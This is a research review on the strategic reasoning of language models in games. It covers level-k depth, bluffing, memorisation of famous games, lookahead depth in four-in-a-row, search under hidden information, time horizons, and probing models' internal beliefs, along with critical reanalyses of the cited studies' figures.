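The last column is calculated from Zhang and Sarkar's formula and is not among their results. They counted an answer as correct if it was the best response to the opponent's most likely choice. But an opponent with λ = 10 doesn't always make its most likely choice, so a different answer may earn more on average. In the all-pay auction, a level-3 opponent bids 3 about 63% of the time and 4 about 23% of the time. Against this opponent, a bid of 4, the answer scored as correct, earns 5.0 on average, while a bid of 5 earns 5.9.

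A player who always made the best-paying bid in this auction would score 10% on exact answers and 90% within one level. The models scored 10–18% and 78–90%, respectively. In Nash demand, a player who always made the best-paying demand would be marked wrong at every depth. The very low scores in these two games are therefore poor evidence that the models failed to infer the opponent's level.

The results don't show that the models calculated expected payoffs. In Ring 11–20, the models gave the answer scored as correct more often than a payoff-maximising player would, which suggests that they often replied only to the opponent's most common choice. Comparing what the models earned with what they could have earned would test this better than accuracy does.

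The same problem affects one apparent breakdown in the modified 11–20 game. At depth 10, the models identified the opponent almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead of 50. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as a retreat to level-0 play. But by their formula, this opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68.3 on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70.

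Zhang and Sarkar also found higher accuracy when a model's chain of thought described the opponent as reasoning about the model's choice. For DeepSeek, accuracy was 21% with such a statement and 10% without. It is unclear whether this reasoning caused the higher accuracy. Sonnet wrote such statements least often, in 6% of trials, yet its overall accuracy works out at about 21%, against 17–18% for the other three models. Models may also write them more often in games where the scored answer is easier to find.

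### How far models go without instructions

A model that can follow ten steps of reasoning on request may take far fewer when it decides for itself. When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) specified the opponent's level of reasoning in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, most reasoning models replied accurately even at high levels, and much of the remaining error in the beauty contest was faulty arithmetic. When they left the level open, OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode usually settled on level 3, with an estimated average depth (*τ*) of 3.3 to 3.7. In 21% of o3's runs and 37% of Claude's, the written reasoning went deeper than the level of the final answer before returning to it. The models could evidently have reasoned further, and in some chains of thought they cited the supposed limits of human players as their reason for stopping.

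Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, used a guessing game less familiar than the beauty contest. Each of two players tries to guess a set multiple of the other's guess, and the players have different multiples and permitted ranges. Suppose player 1 must guess between 100 and 900 and aims for half of player 2's guess, while player 2 must guess between 100 and 500 and aims for one and a half times player 1's. If level 0 guesses at random, a level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to guess 300 on average and so guesses 150. A level-1 player 2 expects an average of 500 and aims for 750, but can guess no higher than 500. A level-2 player 1 expects that guess of 500 and so guesses 250.

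Kader and Lee first checked whether the models could find the best reply to a known guess. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 got nearly all of these questions wrong, so Kader and Lee left them out of the main experiment. The estimates of average depth below come from 16 rounds of the game, repeated 100 times.

| Player | *τ* in the guessing game | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (preview) | 2.84 | 1.78–4.08 |
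| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 1.94 | 1.29–2.91 |
| People | 1.78 | 0.81–3.00 |
| Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0 | 1.51 | 0.68–2.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.00–1.43 |

The intervals overlap so much that even o1's lead over people is uncertain. The ranking also changed with the game. o1's estimated depth was 4.42 in the standard beauty contest and 7.09 with only two players. In the original 11–20 game, o1 showed little reasoning beyond level 1, and Gemini Flash Thinking came out ahead. The claim that o1 reasons about three levels deep therefore holds for only one game.

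In the original 11–20 game, players ask for a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. The best response to any number is one less, except that the best response to 11 is 20, so deeper reasoning never settles on an answer. The equilibrium is a random mixture of the numbers from 15 to 20. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that the models replaced this reasoning with shortcuts, such as choosing an end of the range. Some models referred to the equilibrium in their reasoning but then chose the same one or two numbers almost every time. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.25 to 0.75 hardly changed this. In Kuhn poker, a player with the same habit would always bluff or never bluff, even if it knew that the right rate was one in three.

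### Estimates of precision

In their study of 1,855 games from March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated response precision in Strategic Claim, a game with private information. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have either that number or a higher one. A player who bluffs gains the claimed number plus 2 if the opponent accepts the claim, and loses 4 if the opponent challenges it. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2.

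| Model | λ | Bluffing rate with a 1, 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.22 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 73% |

Pechon-Elkins and Chun attribute the low values of λ mainly to play near the equilibrium, where all actions do about equally well, which makes λ hard to estimate. The average over all models came close to their equilibrium bluffing rate of 34% by the tenth round, but individual models were far from it, Haiku most of all. They note that the 34% is an approximation. It is a rough one, because it assumes that players bluff by claiming 6 and that the opponent challenges every claim of 5 or 6. Against such an opponent, a bluff of 6 always fails and a claim of 4 always succeeds, so a player with a 1, 2 or 3 would do best to always claim 4.

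A low λ was not associated with poor results either. Haiku and GPT-5-mini both had a λ of 0.05 in this game, but Haiku had the highest rating of the seven models and GPT-5-mini had the second lowest. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in any round by betraying the other, six of the seven models had a λ of about 0.01. Cooperation averaged about 70%, and a formula that counts only the current round's payoff treats cooperation as a mistake.

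The estimates also changed with the game's description and the model's version. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the story around Strategic Claim with a formal or minimal description, Haiku's bluffing rate fell from 59% to zero. A model that bluffs under one description can evidently find the bluff, so its failure to bluff under another isn't evidence of a planning limit. Between DeepSeek V3 and V3.2, λ rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 and the bluffing rate fell from 52% to 29%.

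### Do models remember the answers?

Economists have written about the beauty contest and the prisoner's dilemma for decades, so a model may reproduce the usual answer without working it out. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this by generating new games as payoff tables without names or stories. Qwen3.5-9B solved textbook games perfectly. On the anonymous tables, it came close to equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even though they counted the best of four attempts. Choosing the single action with the best worst-case payoff met the same standard in 72%, 74% and 28% of games.

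These results show that success on a famous game can come from recall, at least in a small model. They are less informative about depth of reasoning, because the model had to calculate equilibrium probabilities and reply with only those numbers in a fixed format. The larger Qwen3-32B produced a valid reply only 8% of the time, so the test partly measured formatting. Training also removed much of the failure. After Nie and colleagues trained the smaller model only on solved games with two or three actions, it succeeded in 61% of the five-action games.

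Changing a famous game is another way to detect recall. Georgousis and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs so that the equilibrium moved, and according to Zhang and Sarkar the models kept playing the familiar strategy. Kader and Lee changed the beauty contest's multiplier from two-thirds to four-thirds, which moves the equilibrium from 0 to 100. The estimated depth of reasoning fell to 0.95 for o1 and to zero for every other model. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly learned versions in which further reasoning leads to lower numbers. But the estimate for people was also low, at 0.36, so the upward version may be harder for other reasons.

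Memorisation can't easily explain accurate play in Ring 11–20, which Zhang and Sarkar invented, or in an unlabelled table game with six actions per player, which Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli designed for the same purpose. The table game isn't adversarial, because both players always receive the same payoff. In both games, the prompt told the model what level of opponent it faced. The memorisation objection is therefore strong against depth estimates from famous games played without guidance, but weak against the finding that models can carry out a chain of best responses when told how long it should be.

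### Is overestimating an opponent a planning error?

Reasoning more steps ahead is not always better. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) in which language models guessed around 18 in the beauty contest and people guessed around 37. The winning number against a group averaging 37 is about 25, so the models reasoned too many steps ahead.

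Models can adjust to a description of the opponent. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that when o3 knew it faced people, it usually played level 2, a guess of about 22, which is close to right. Against another language model, it played the equilibrium. Whether this overestimates the other model's depth of reasoning depends on how that model predicts its own opponent will play.

How much a player loses by overestimating the opponent's depth of reasoning depends on the game. In the modified 11–20 game, the best reply to an opponent who asks for 68 is 66, which earns 90. Going one level too deep earns 64, and stopping one level short earns 68. In the all-pay auction, the best reply to a bid of 3 is 4, which earns 8. Going one level too deep earns 7, but stopping one level short produces a tie and earns only 3. A player who is unsure of the opponent's level is therefore better off erring toward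 extra depth in the auction, but not in the 11–20 game.

Overestimating an opponent is a planning error, since it leads to worse choices, but it comes from a wrong belief about the opponent rather than a limit on strategic depth. The player has taken every step of reasoning it needed and some that it didn't. A larger reasoning budget could make those choices worse if the model uses it to take further steps. Telling the player the opponent's true level should remove the error, whereas a player who can't carry out enough steps would still fail.

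Experience could also correct the belief, but there is little evidence on this. In Kader and Lee's repeated beauty contest, most models chose numbers close to zero by the tenth round. However, they were playing copies of themselves, whose choices were also moving toward zero, so the experiment didn't test whether they would notice an opponent who continues to reason only a few steps ahead. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round game where players contribute to a shared fund. People contribute less over the rounds as they see others holding back, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. These models are small and older, and in a cooperative game, a tendency to be generous would look the same as a failure to learn.

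In Kuhn poker, a first player who overestimates the opponent's sophistication loses chips by calling to catch bluffs that the opponent never makes. Suppose the second player never bluffs. When the first player holds the queen, she breaks even on average if she checks and folds to every bet. If she checks and calls every bet because a skilled opponent would sometimes be bluffing, she loses an average of half a chip per hand.

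## How many moves ahead do models plan?

Researchers usually study lookahead depth in games such as chess, where hidden information can't explain a bad move. They can fit a search model to a player's choices, or compare positions that differ in how many moves ahead the decisive consequence comes. With language models, they can also read the chain of thought, which includes many of the moves the model considered.

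### Estimating depth from moves alone

In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search model to people's moves in a version of four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. The model scores positions by features such as unblocked pairs and threes, explores promising continuations, and passes the scores back up the tree, assuming each player picks the best available move. The researchers estimate how far a person looked ahead from the search depth that best reproduces that person's moves. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), and that the depth rises with expertise. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports an average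 fitted search depth of about five.

People also adjust how far ahead they plan to the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in puzzles that required a planning depth of 1 to 8. At every level, their first plans matched the simulated planner with exactly the required depth more often than any other. An average over all the puzzles would have hidden this adjustment.

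Chess puzzles allow a similar comparison, but many require little search. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image and video generators, labels each puzzle with the shallowest depth at which the chess engine Stockfish finds the answer. Stockfish found 7,748 of about 10,000 answers at depth 1, and only 145 required a depth of 10 or more. The video model found the right first move in 92% of mates in one, 77% of mates in three and 64% of mates in four or more. It found only 58% in puzzles without a mate, so it may recognise mating patterns, and its decline on longer mates isn't a clean measure of planning depth.

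Teo varied the stated length of repeated games. When players know which round is the last, a selfish player gains by betraying the other in that round, and can work backwards to see that there is no reason to cooperate in earlier rounds either. The smaller models Teo tested ignored the stated length. The more capable ones adjusted their general strategy to it, but none worked backwards from the end. Betraying in the last round requires no lookahead, so a trained preference for cooperation could also explain part of the result. Teo notes that other researchers have seen frontier models betray in the last round.

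The amount of text a model writes does not measure how many moves ahead it plans. *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025), a study of a Vietnamese board game, uses "planning depth" to mean the number of steps a model writes per move. Llama 3.3 70B wrote more than 250 steps for some moves, but a model could write that many about the current position without considering the opponent's next reply.

### Search trees in the chain of thought

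Chen and colleagues ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 models. On each turn, the prompt gave the rules and the current board as text. The commercial models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the researchers analysed the 14 entries whose full reasoning they could read. These included DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-235B and two reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-120B. All 14 dated from 2025 or earlier.

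GPT-5 then converted 9,696 chains of thought into search trees. The first layer holds the moves the model considered playing, the second holds the replies it expected, and so on. In a check of 140 trees, GPT-5 and a human annotator agreed on the maximum depth in 98.6% of cases.

The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78. At a depth of 1.00, a model lists its own options without considering any reply. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, depth made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that depth is useless, because there were only 14 data points and breadth and depth tended to rise together. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more games on its high reasoning setting than on medium.

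The comparison with people is less reliable than it may appear. The human estimates come from a model fitted to moves, while the language models' figures count only moves named in the text, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A language model may also evaluate continuations without writing them down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, estimates that this newer model, without any chain of thought, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, so a tree extracted from its text could miss much of its search.

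Qwen3-32B, the model studied in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), shows less sign of such hidden calculation. On tasks such as deciding whether a count is odd or even, the final answer was detectable in its internal state only about one step before the reasoning ended. However, whether a count is odd or even depends on every digit, so even someone calculating carefully would have the answer only at the end.

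### Does deeper search change the move?

In four-in-a-row, a move can make three in a row but allow a reply that creates two winning threats at once. A player who acts on deeper search rejects such a move. To test whether language models act on deeper search, Chen and colleagues scored each candidate move in two ways. Full-tree scoring evaluates the positions at the ends of the lines the model wrote out and passes those values back to the candidate move. Myopic scoring uses only the board immediately after the candidate move.

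Myopic scoring predicted choices better than full-tree scoring for all 13 models with enough data. When only one method predicted the actual move, myopic scoring was correct in 1,236 turns and full-tree scoring in 512. Van Opheusden and colleagues found the opposite for people.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a mixture of the two, in which the value of a position is

*V*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)*h*(*s*) + *γV*(best next position),

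where *h* is the score of the board itself and "best" means best for the player about to move. At *γ* = 0 the scoring is myopic, and at *γ* = 1 it uses the full tree. The fitted value was close to zero for every model. With a more general set of board features, it rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of them. At 0.44, the highest value, everything from the opponent's reply onwards has 44% of the weight, and everything from the model's own next move onwards has 19%.

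A myopic model can still take the opponent into account. The board score includes the opponent's unblocked threes, which signal an immediate loss, so a player can avoid that loss without simulating the opponent's reply. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues removed parts of three models' chains of thought and had each model choose again based on what remained.

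| Text removed | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the model's own first move | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs on the opponent's replies | 2.1–3.7% |

The model's choice evidently depends on what it wrote about the chosen move, and barely on what it wrote about the opponent's replies. The deeper analysis may still have influenced the choice, because a model may state its verdict, such as that a move looks strong, in a paragraph that names only that move. Keeping that paragraph would preserve the conclusion of the deeper search after the search itself was removed. The better fit of myopic scoring is stronger evidence of shallow planning because it doesn't depend on how the text was divided.

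A neural network trained to play chess has a similar gap between calculation and choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where this network plays the wrong move; 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice. The third move of the correct line could still be read from the network's internal state with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles it solved. Its learned preferences seem to override the correct line even when it has already represented that line internally.

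Ignoring deep lines may be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's picture of the board may become less reliable with every simulated move. If each simulated ply is correct 90% of the time, a five-ply line is entirely correct only 59% of the time. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) supports the premise, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash predicted game states less accurately the more steps they had to simulate. Models may therefore make shallow choices because they have trouble simulating moves, and they might look further if they could track the board more reliably.

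### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

A model can also lose a game for reasons that have little to do with planning. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had win rates of 32% and 42% against an opponent that moved at random, but only 62% and 74% of their games, respectively, reached a normal end. When GPT-4.1 combined each model's answers with those of copies of GPT-4.1-mini, every game finished and the win rates rose to 63% and 79%. The extra models may also have improved the moves, but failures to follow the game's instructions accounted for part of the poor results. *ChessArena* (2025) tests knowledge of legal moves, choice of a single move and puzzle solving separately.

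*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the prompt named one or more words, and the model had to look up their values and add them to a running total. Because the prompt supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied all the required knowledge, any failure was a failure of execution.

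If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. The number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is therefore about

*H*<sub>*s*</sub> = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps. A small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

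Actual models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

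Written reasoning also increased how many steps a model could complete in a single turn. Without it, none of the large models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers correctly in at least 80% of attempts, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, this would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

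A sum is easier than a game in that its parts can be added in any order, whereas each move in a game depends on the previous one. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more sequential puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of *n* checkers swap places in (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. Dividing the puzzle strictly into separate steps let OpenAI's o4-mini solve it up to *n* = 11, or 143 moves. A method that also helped the model recover from errors extended this to *n* = 13, or 195 moves. Neither task has an opponent, so these figures measure how many steps of a plan a model can follow, not how many moves ahead it looks when choosing one.

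### Why hidden information makes lookahead harder

A chess search starts from one known position, but in a game with hidden information, it is a mistake for a player to search only the situations that fit their own cards. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, explain why with a poker player who holds two kings. If every simulated situation gives the player two kings, the simulated opponent's best strategy will account for them, as if the opponent could see them.

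The same mistake would make the second player in Kuhn poker stop bluffing. Suppose he holds the jack and the first player has checked. If he searches only deals in which he has the jack, the simulated opponent calls every bet, because either card she could hold beats the jack. Betting then loses two chips and checking loses one, so he never bluffs. Searching more moves ahead wouldn't help, because the hand ends with her reply. He has to include the deals in which he holds the queen or the king, because the real opponent's response depends on what he would do with those cards.

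In a game with hidden information, a search must cover every situation that fits the public information and track how likely each one is. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) uses the term "public belief state" for the public information together with these probabilities. The probabilities change as the search revises its strategy. In Kuhn poker, for example, changing how often the second player bluffs changes what the first player should believe about his card when he bets. That changes her best response, and so the value of the bet that the search was trying to calculate.

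Kubíček and Lisý's program, LAMIR, first learns from recorded games how each player's private situation changes after every pair of actions. Since the number of private situations may be very large, it sorts them into at most *L* groups per player. When it has to move, it builds a tree from every combination of the two players' groups. At the depth limit, it lets both players choose among several ways of continuing, a remedy Brown and colleagues introduced. It then calculates strategies for all the groups at once, plays the one for the group it is in, and carries the probabilities and values forward to its next decision.

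When both players choose from |*A*| actions at the same time, a search *D* rounds deep can contain up to

Σ<sub>*d*=0…*D*</sub> *L*<sup>2</sup>|*A*|<sup>2*d*</sup>

positions. Kubíček and Lisý tested a version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, with five cards per player and up to 30 private situations for each. Looking one round ahead with *L* = 30 can involve 23,400 positions. If both players knew everything, so that *L* = 1, the figure would be 26.

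Even a short search can improve play if it covers the hidden possibilities. In small games, LAMIR searched only one round ahead, and with enough groups it was less exploitable than RNaD, a program that learns a strategy in advance and does no search during play. In larger versions of Goofspiel, LAMIR won 54% to 80% of its games against RNaD. Both are specialised programs, and LAMIR isn't designed for games with chance events such as dealing cards.

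Estimates of planning depth from four-in-a-row can't simply be carried over to poker. A language model might look three plies ahead in poker but plan as if its opponent could see its cards. Counting the moves in its chain of thought would miss that error. Checking whether the model considers what it would have done with other cards would reveal more.

### Long tasks and short lookahead

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does this by fitting a curve relating the model's success to the tasks' human completion times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, and treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the set of tasks used. The results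 also became more sensitive to the method of analysis as models approached the limit of that set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve on tasks whose results can be checked automatically but were weaker at judgment. The models also designed evaluations, but METR staff found none of them useful.

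A model can complete a 16-hour task without planning 16 hours ahead. A programming project may consist of hundreds of small decisions, and the model can run its code, read the error message and try again. It can also keep track of its work in notes and files. The models in the four-in-a-row tournament, by contrast, couldn't take back a move.

Mistakes also do more damage when there is an opponent. A plan that works in nine out of ten equally likely continuations succeeds 90% of the time without an opponent, but an opponent who sees the tenth continuation will choose it every time. A model can therefore be reliable over a long task and still lose to a short combination of moves it failed to consider.

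Lookahead can also matter in tasks without an opponent. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time made short-sighted errors early and rarely recovered, while agents with explicit lookahead stayed on a correct path for longer. Models' long horizons on METR's tasks may partly reflect how often those tasks allow them to recover from mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons are far shorter on real research work than on benchmarks.

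Human completion time also measures difficulty unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

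The 16-hour horizon and the depth of 1.78 plies also come from different models. Chen and colleagues could read full chains of thought only from models released by the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview is newer, and its search depth in four-in-a-row is unknown.

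## Does play fail in forming beliefs or in acting on them?

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the queen, checks and faces a bet. She should call only if the chance that her opponent holds the jack is above one in four. Her opponent rarely bluffs, so the true chance is one in ten, but she calls. She may think the jack and the king are equally likely, or she may judge the chance correctly and call anyway. Both mistakes cost her the same amount, but a better estimate of the opponent's card would fix only the first. An experimenter has to measure her belief separately from her action to tell which mistake she made.

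Researchers first saw in simpler tasks that language models can work out the right choice and fail to act on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a task in which Gemma2 27B repeatedly chose among options with unknown rewards. The model had to calculate a score for each option, with a bonus for options it had rarely tried, and choose the option with the highest score. It worked out the right option 89% of the time, yet it often chose the best of the options it had already tried. Sobotka and colleagues looked for failures in both forming beliefs and acting on them in games with hidden information.

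### Reading a belief from a model's activations

The experiments used three games. In the repeated matrix games, two players choose action A or B at the same time, and the payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10. The model receives the payoffs and a history of up to 30 rounds, but not the fixed probability with which its opponent plays A. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, the hidden information is an opponent's card, numbered from 1 to 20. The Chameleon is a party game in which four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the secret word.

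The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all released in 2024 or 2025. Their developers published the weights, so researchers can inspect the activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. The models had to reply with only their action, without writing out any reasoning.

Just before the model chooses, one of its middle layers holds a list of several thousand numbers, **h**. A linear probe calculates **Wh** + **b** and converts the result into a probability for each possible value of the hidden fact. Sobotka and colleagues fitted **W** and **b** on 65% of the games, used 15% to choose settings, and tested the probe on the remaining 20%, without changing the language model. They also asked each model to state its belief about the hidden fact.

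A probe more powerful than a linear one might work out the hidden fact on its own instead of reading the model's estimate. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a linear probe could be enough. The probability of a future event is a weighted sum over the hidden possibilities, and the weights are the player's beliefs. For example, if an opponent calls with every king and half her queens, the chance of a call is the probability of a king plus half the probability of a queen. Beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read would therefore help a network predict such events, although this doesn't prove that any particular network has them.

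### More accurate than the models' own answers

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word. The possible words change with every category, so Sobotka and colleagues could not train a probe on a fixed list. Instead, they looked for the candidate word whose internal representation in the model was closest to the activations. This weaker method probably explains the exception.

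The comparison favours the probes in the other four cases because each probe learned from hundreds or thousands of solved games, while the models answered without such training. If a model always overestimated the opponent's card by two, a probe could learn to correct the error, but the model's own answer would still be wrong. The results show that the activations contain useful information missing from the models' answers, but not that a model has the right answer and misreports it. Versions of Qwen3 without instruction training mostly showed the same gap, so that training is not the main cause.

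### Combining inferences

In another set of matrix games, the opponent was one of two types, and the model had to infer which. In the easiest condition, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, so the model only had to compare these figures with the history. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder condition, each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds, and probe accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest condition, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to calculate two equilibrium strategies before comparing them with the history. Accuracy there was sometimes close to chance.

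A nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the information had not just moved into a form that the linear probe missed. But the hardest condition may also provide weaker evidence about the type. In the example prompt for the easiest condition, the two types play A 28% and 63% of the time. In the example for the hardest, the equilibrium probabilities work out to about 51% and 70%. After eight rounds, an ideal observer would identify the type about 85% of the time in the easy example but only 72% in the hard one. Weaker evidence is a less likely explanation for the drop in the blue-and-red condition, because a second pair of strategies gives an ideal observer another chance to tell the types apart.

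### Updating over a long game

The same example shows how beliefs should change with new evidence. Suppose that the two types are equally likely at first and the opponent plays A. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the second type as

0.63 / (0.63 + 0.28) = 69%.

If the opponent then plays B, which the first type does 72% of the time and the second 37%, the probability falls to

(0.69 × 0.37) / (0.69 × 0.37 + 0.31 × 0.72) = 53%,

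or 54% without rounding along the way. In terms of odds, every A multiplies the odds of the second type by 2.25 and every B multiplies them by 0.51, however late in the game it comes.

Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the changes in a model's log odds and the changes Bayes' rule requires. For the probed beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. The changes also became too small. For example, if Bayes' rule required a move from 50% to 69%, a model that changed its log odds by half the required amount would only reach 60%. The models' stated beliefs were less consistent with Bayes' rule than the probed beliefs in the early rounds, and they also became less consistent as the games went on.

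The matrix games give clearer evidence of drift because the prompt states both strategies. In poker and The Chameleon, the required change in belief depends on what the opponent's model would have done with every other possible card or role. An observer that predicts this behaviour poorly will appear inconsistent even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly to its own predictions.

Llama's memory of the opponent's actions was also uneven. In round 15 of the matrix games, probes recovered the first and latest actions from its activations more easily than those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and betraying in between, but they did not test it. When the opponent's strategy is fixed, only the number of times it played each action matters, so a model could forget the order without forming a worse belief.

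### From belief to action

To test whether the models acted on their beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each would have earned by playing the best response to the strategy the probe decoded. That response would have improved the expected payoff in about 95% of the matrix games.

The 95% figure overstates how often models failed to use a belief about the opponent. Since the payoffs are independent random numbers, one action is better against every possible opponent in half the games. In the example prompt, a player earns 9.6 or 7.9 from B and only 4.2 or 4.4 from A. If every opponent strategy is equally likely, a player who simply assumes the opponent is equally likely to take either action would choose the better action in about 86% of games. In those games, always making that choice would beat any player who gives the worse action even a small probability. Most of the 95% could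 therefore come from models that hesitate between a good and a bad action, whether or not they have a useful belief.

Bias toward the letter A accounts for some of the bad choices. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, the model often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was best, its probability was much lower and varied widely. An early version of the study attributed this to A being listed first, but the model still preferred A when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt made the choices more balanced.

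Models that received their decoded beliefs in the prompt changed their choices considerably but didn't consistently earn more. If lack of access to their beliefs had been the only problem, stating them should have helped. The models may also have had trouble calculating the best response, which requires multiplying each payoff by a probability and comparing two sums without writing anything down.

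Sobotka and colleagues also tried to change the beliefs directly by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations, a technique called steering. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made when the new belief was true. This happened in about 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance.

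### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use when it chooses a move. It might also work out the hidden fact from moves and payoffs that the model has only stored. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw history and payoffs. The predictor estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe on Llama's activations did, as expected, since the strategy is roughly the share of rounds in which the opponent played A. But it did no better than chance on the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, where the probe did much better.

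Llama must therefore have transformed the raw information in a way that made the equilibrium and type easier for a linear probe to read. This doesn't show that Llama had calculated them for its own use, because a network can combine its inputs in many ways that happen to help a probe. The test covered only Llama in the matrix games, so it doesn't show what the probes read in poker.

In the hardest condition of Sobotka and colleagues' two-type games, where the probes were least accurate about the opponent's type, Llama still chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen 86% of the time, so the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions without inferring a type. *Position* (2024), a paper on tests of whether models understand other minds, similarly describes a trained reasoning model that adapted to its partner better than it predicted the partner's actions.

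Weak steering results are also ambiguous, because the probe's weights may point to a by-product of the belief that doesn't affect the choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss 20B as it moved through a small maze. Steering its activations toward a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random change of the same size. They conclude only that these interventions failed to control the move, and the information could still have influenced it.

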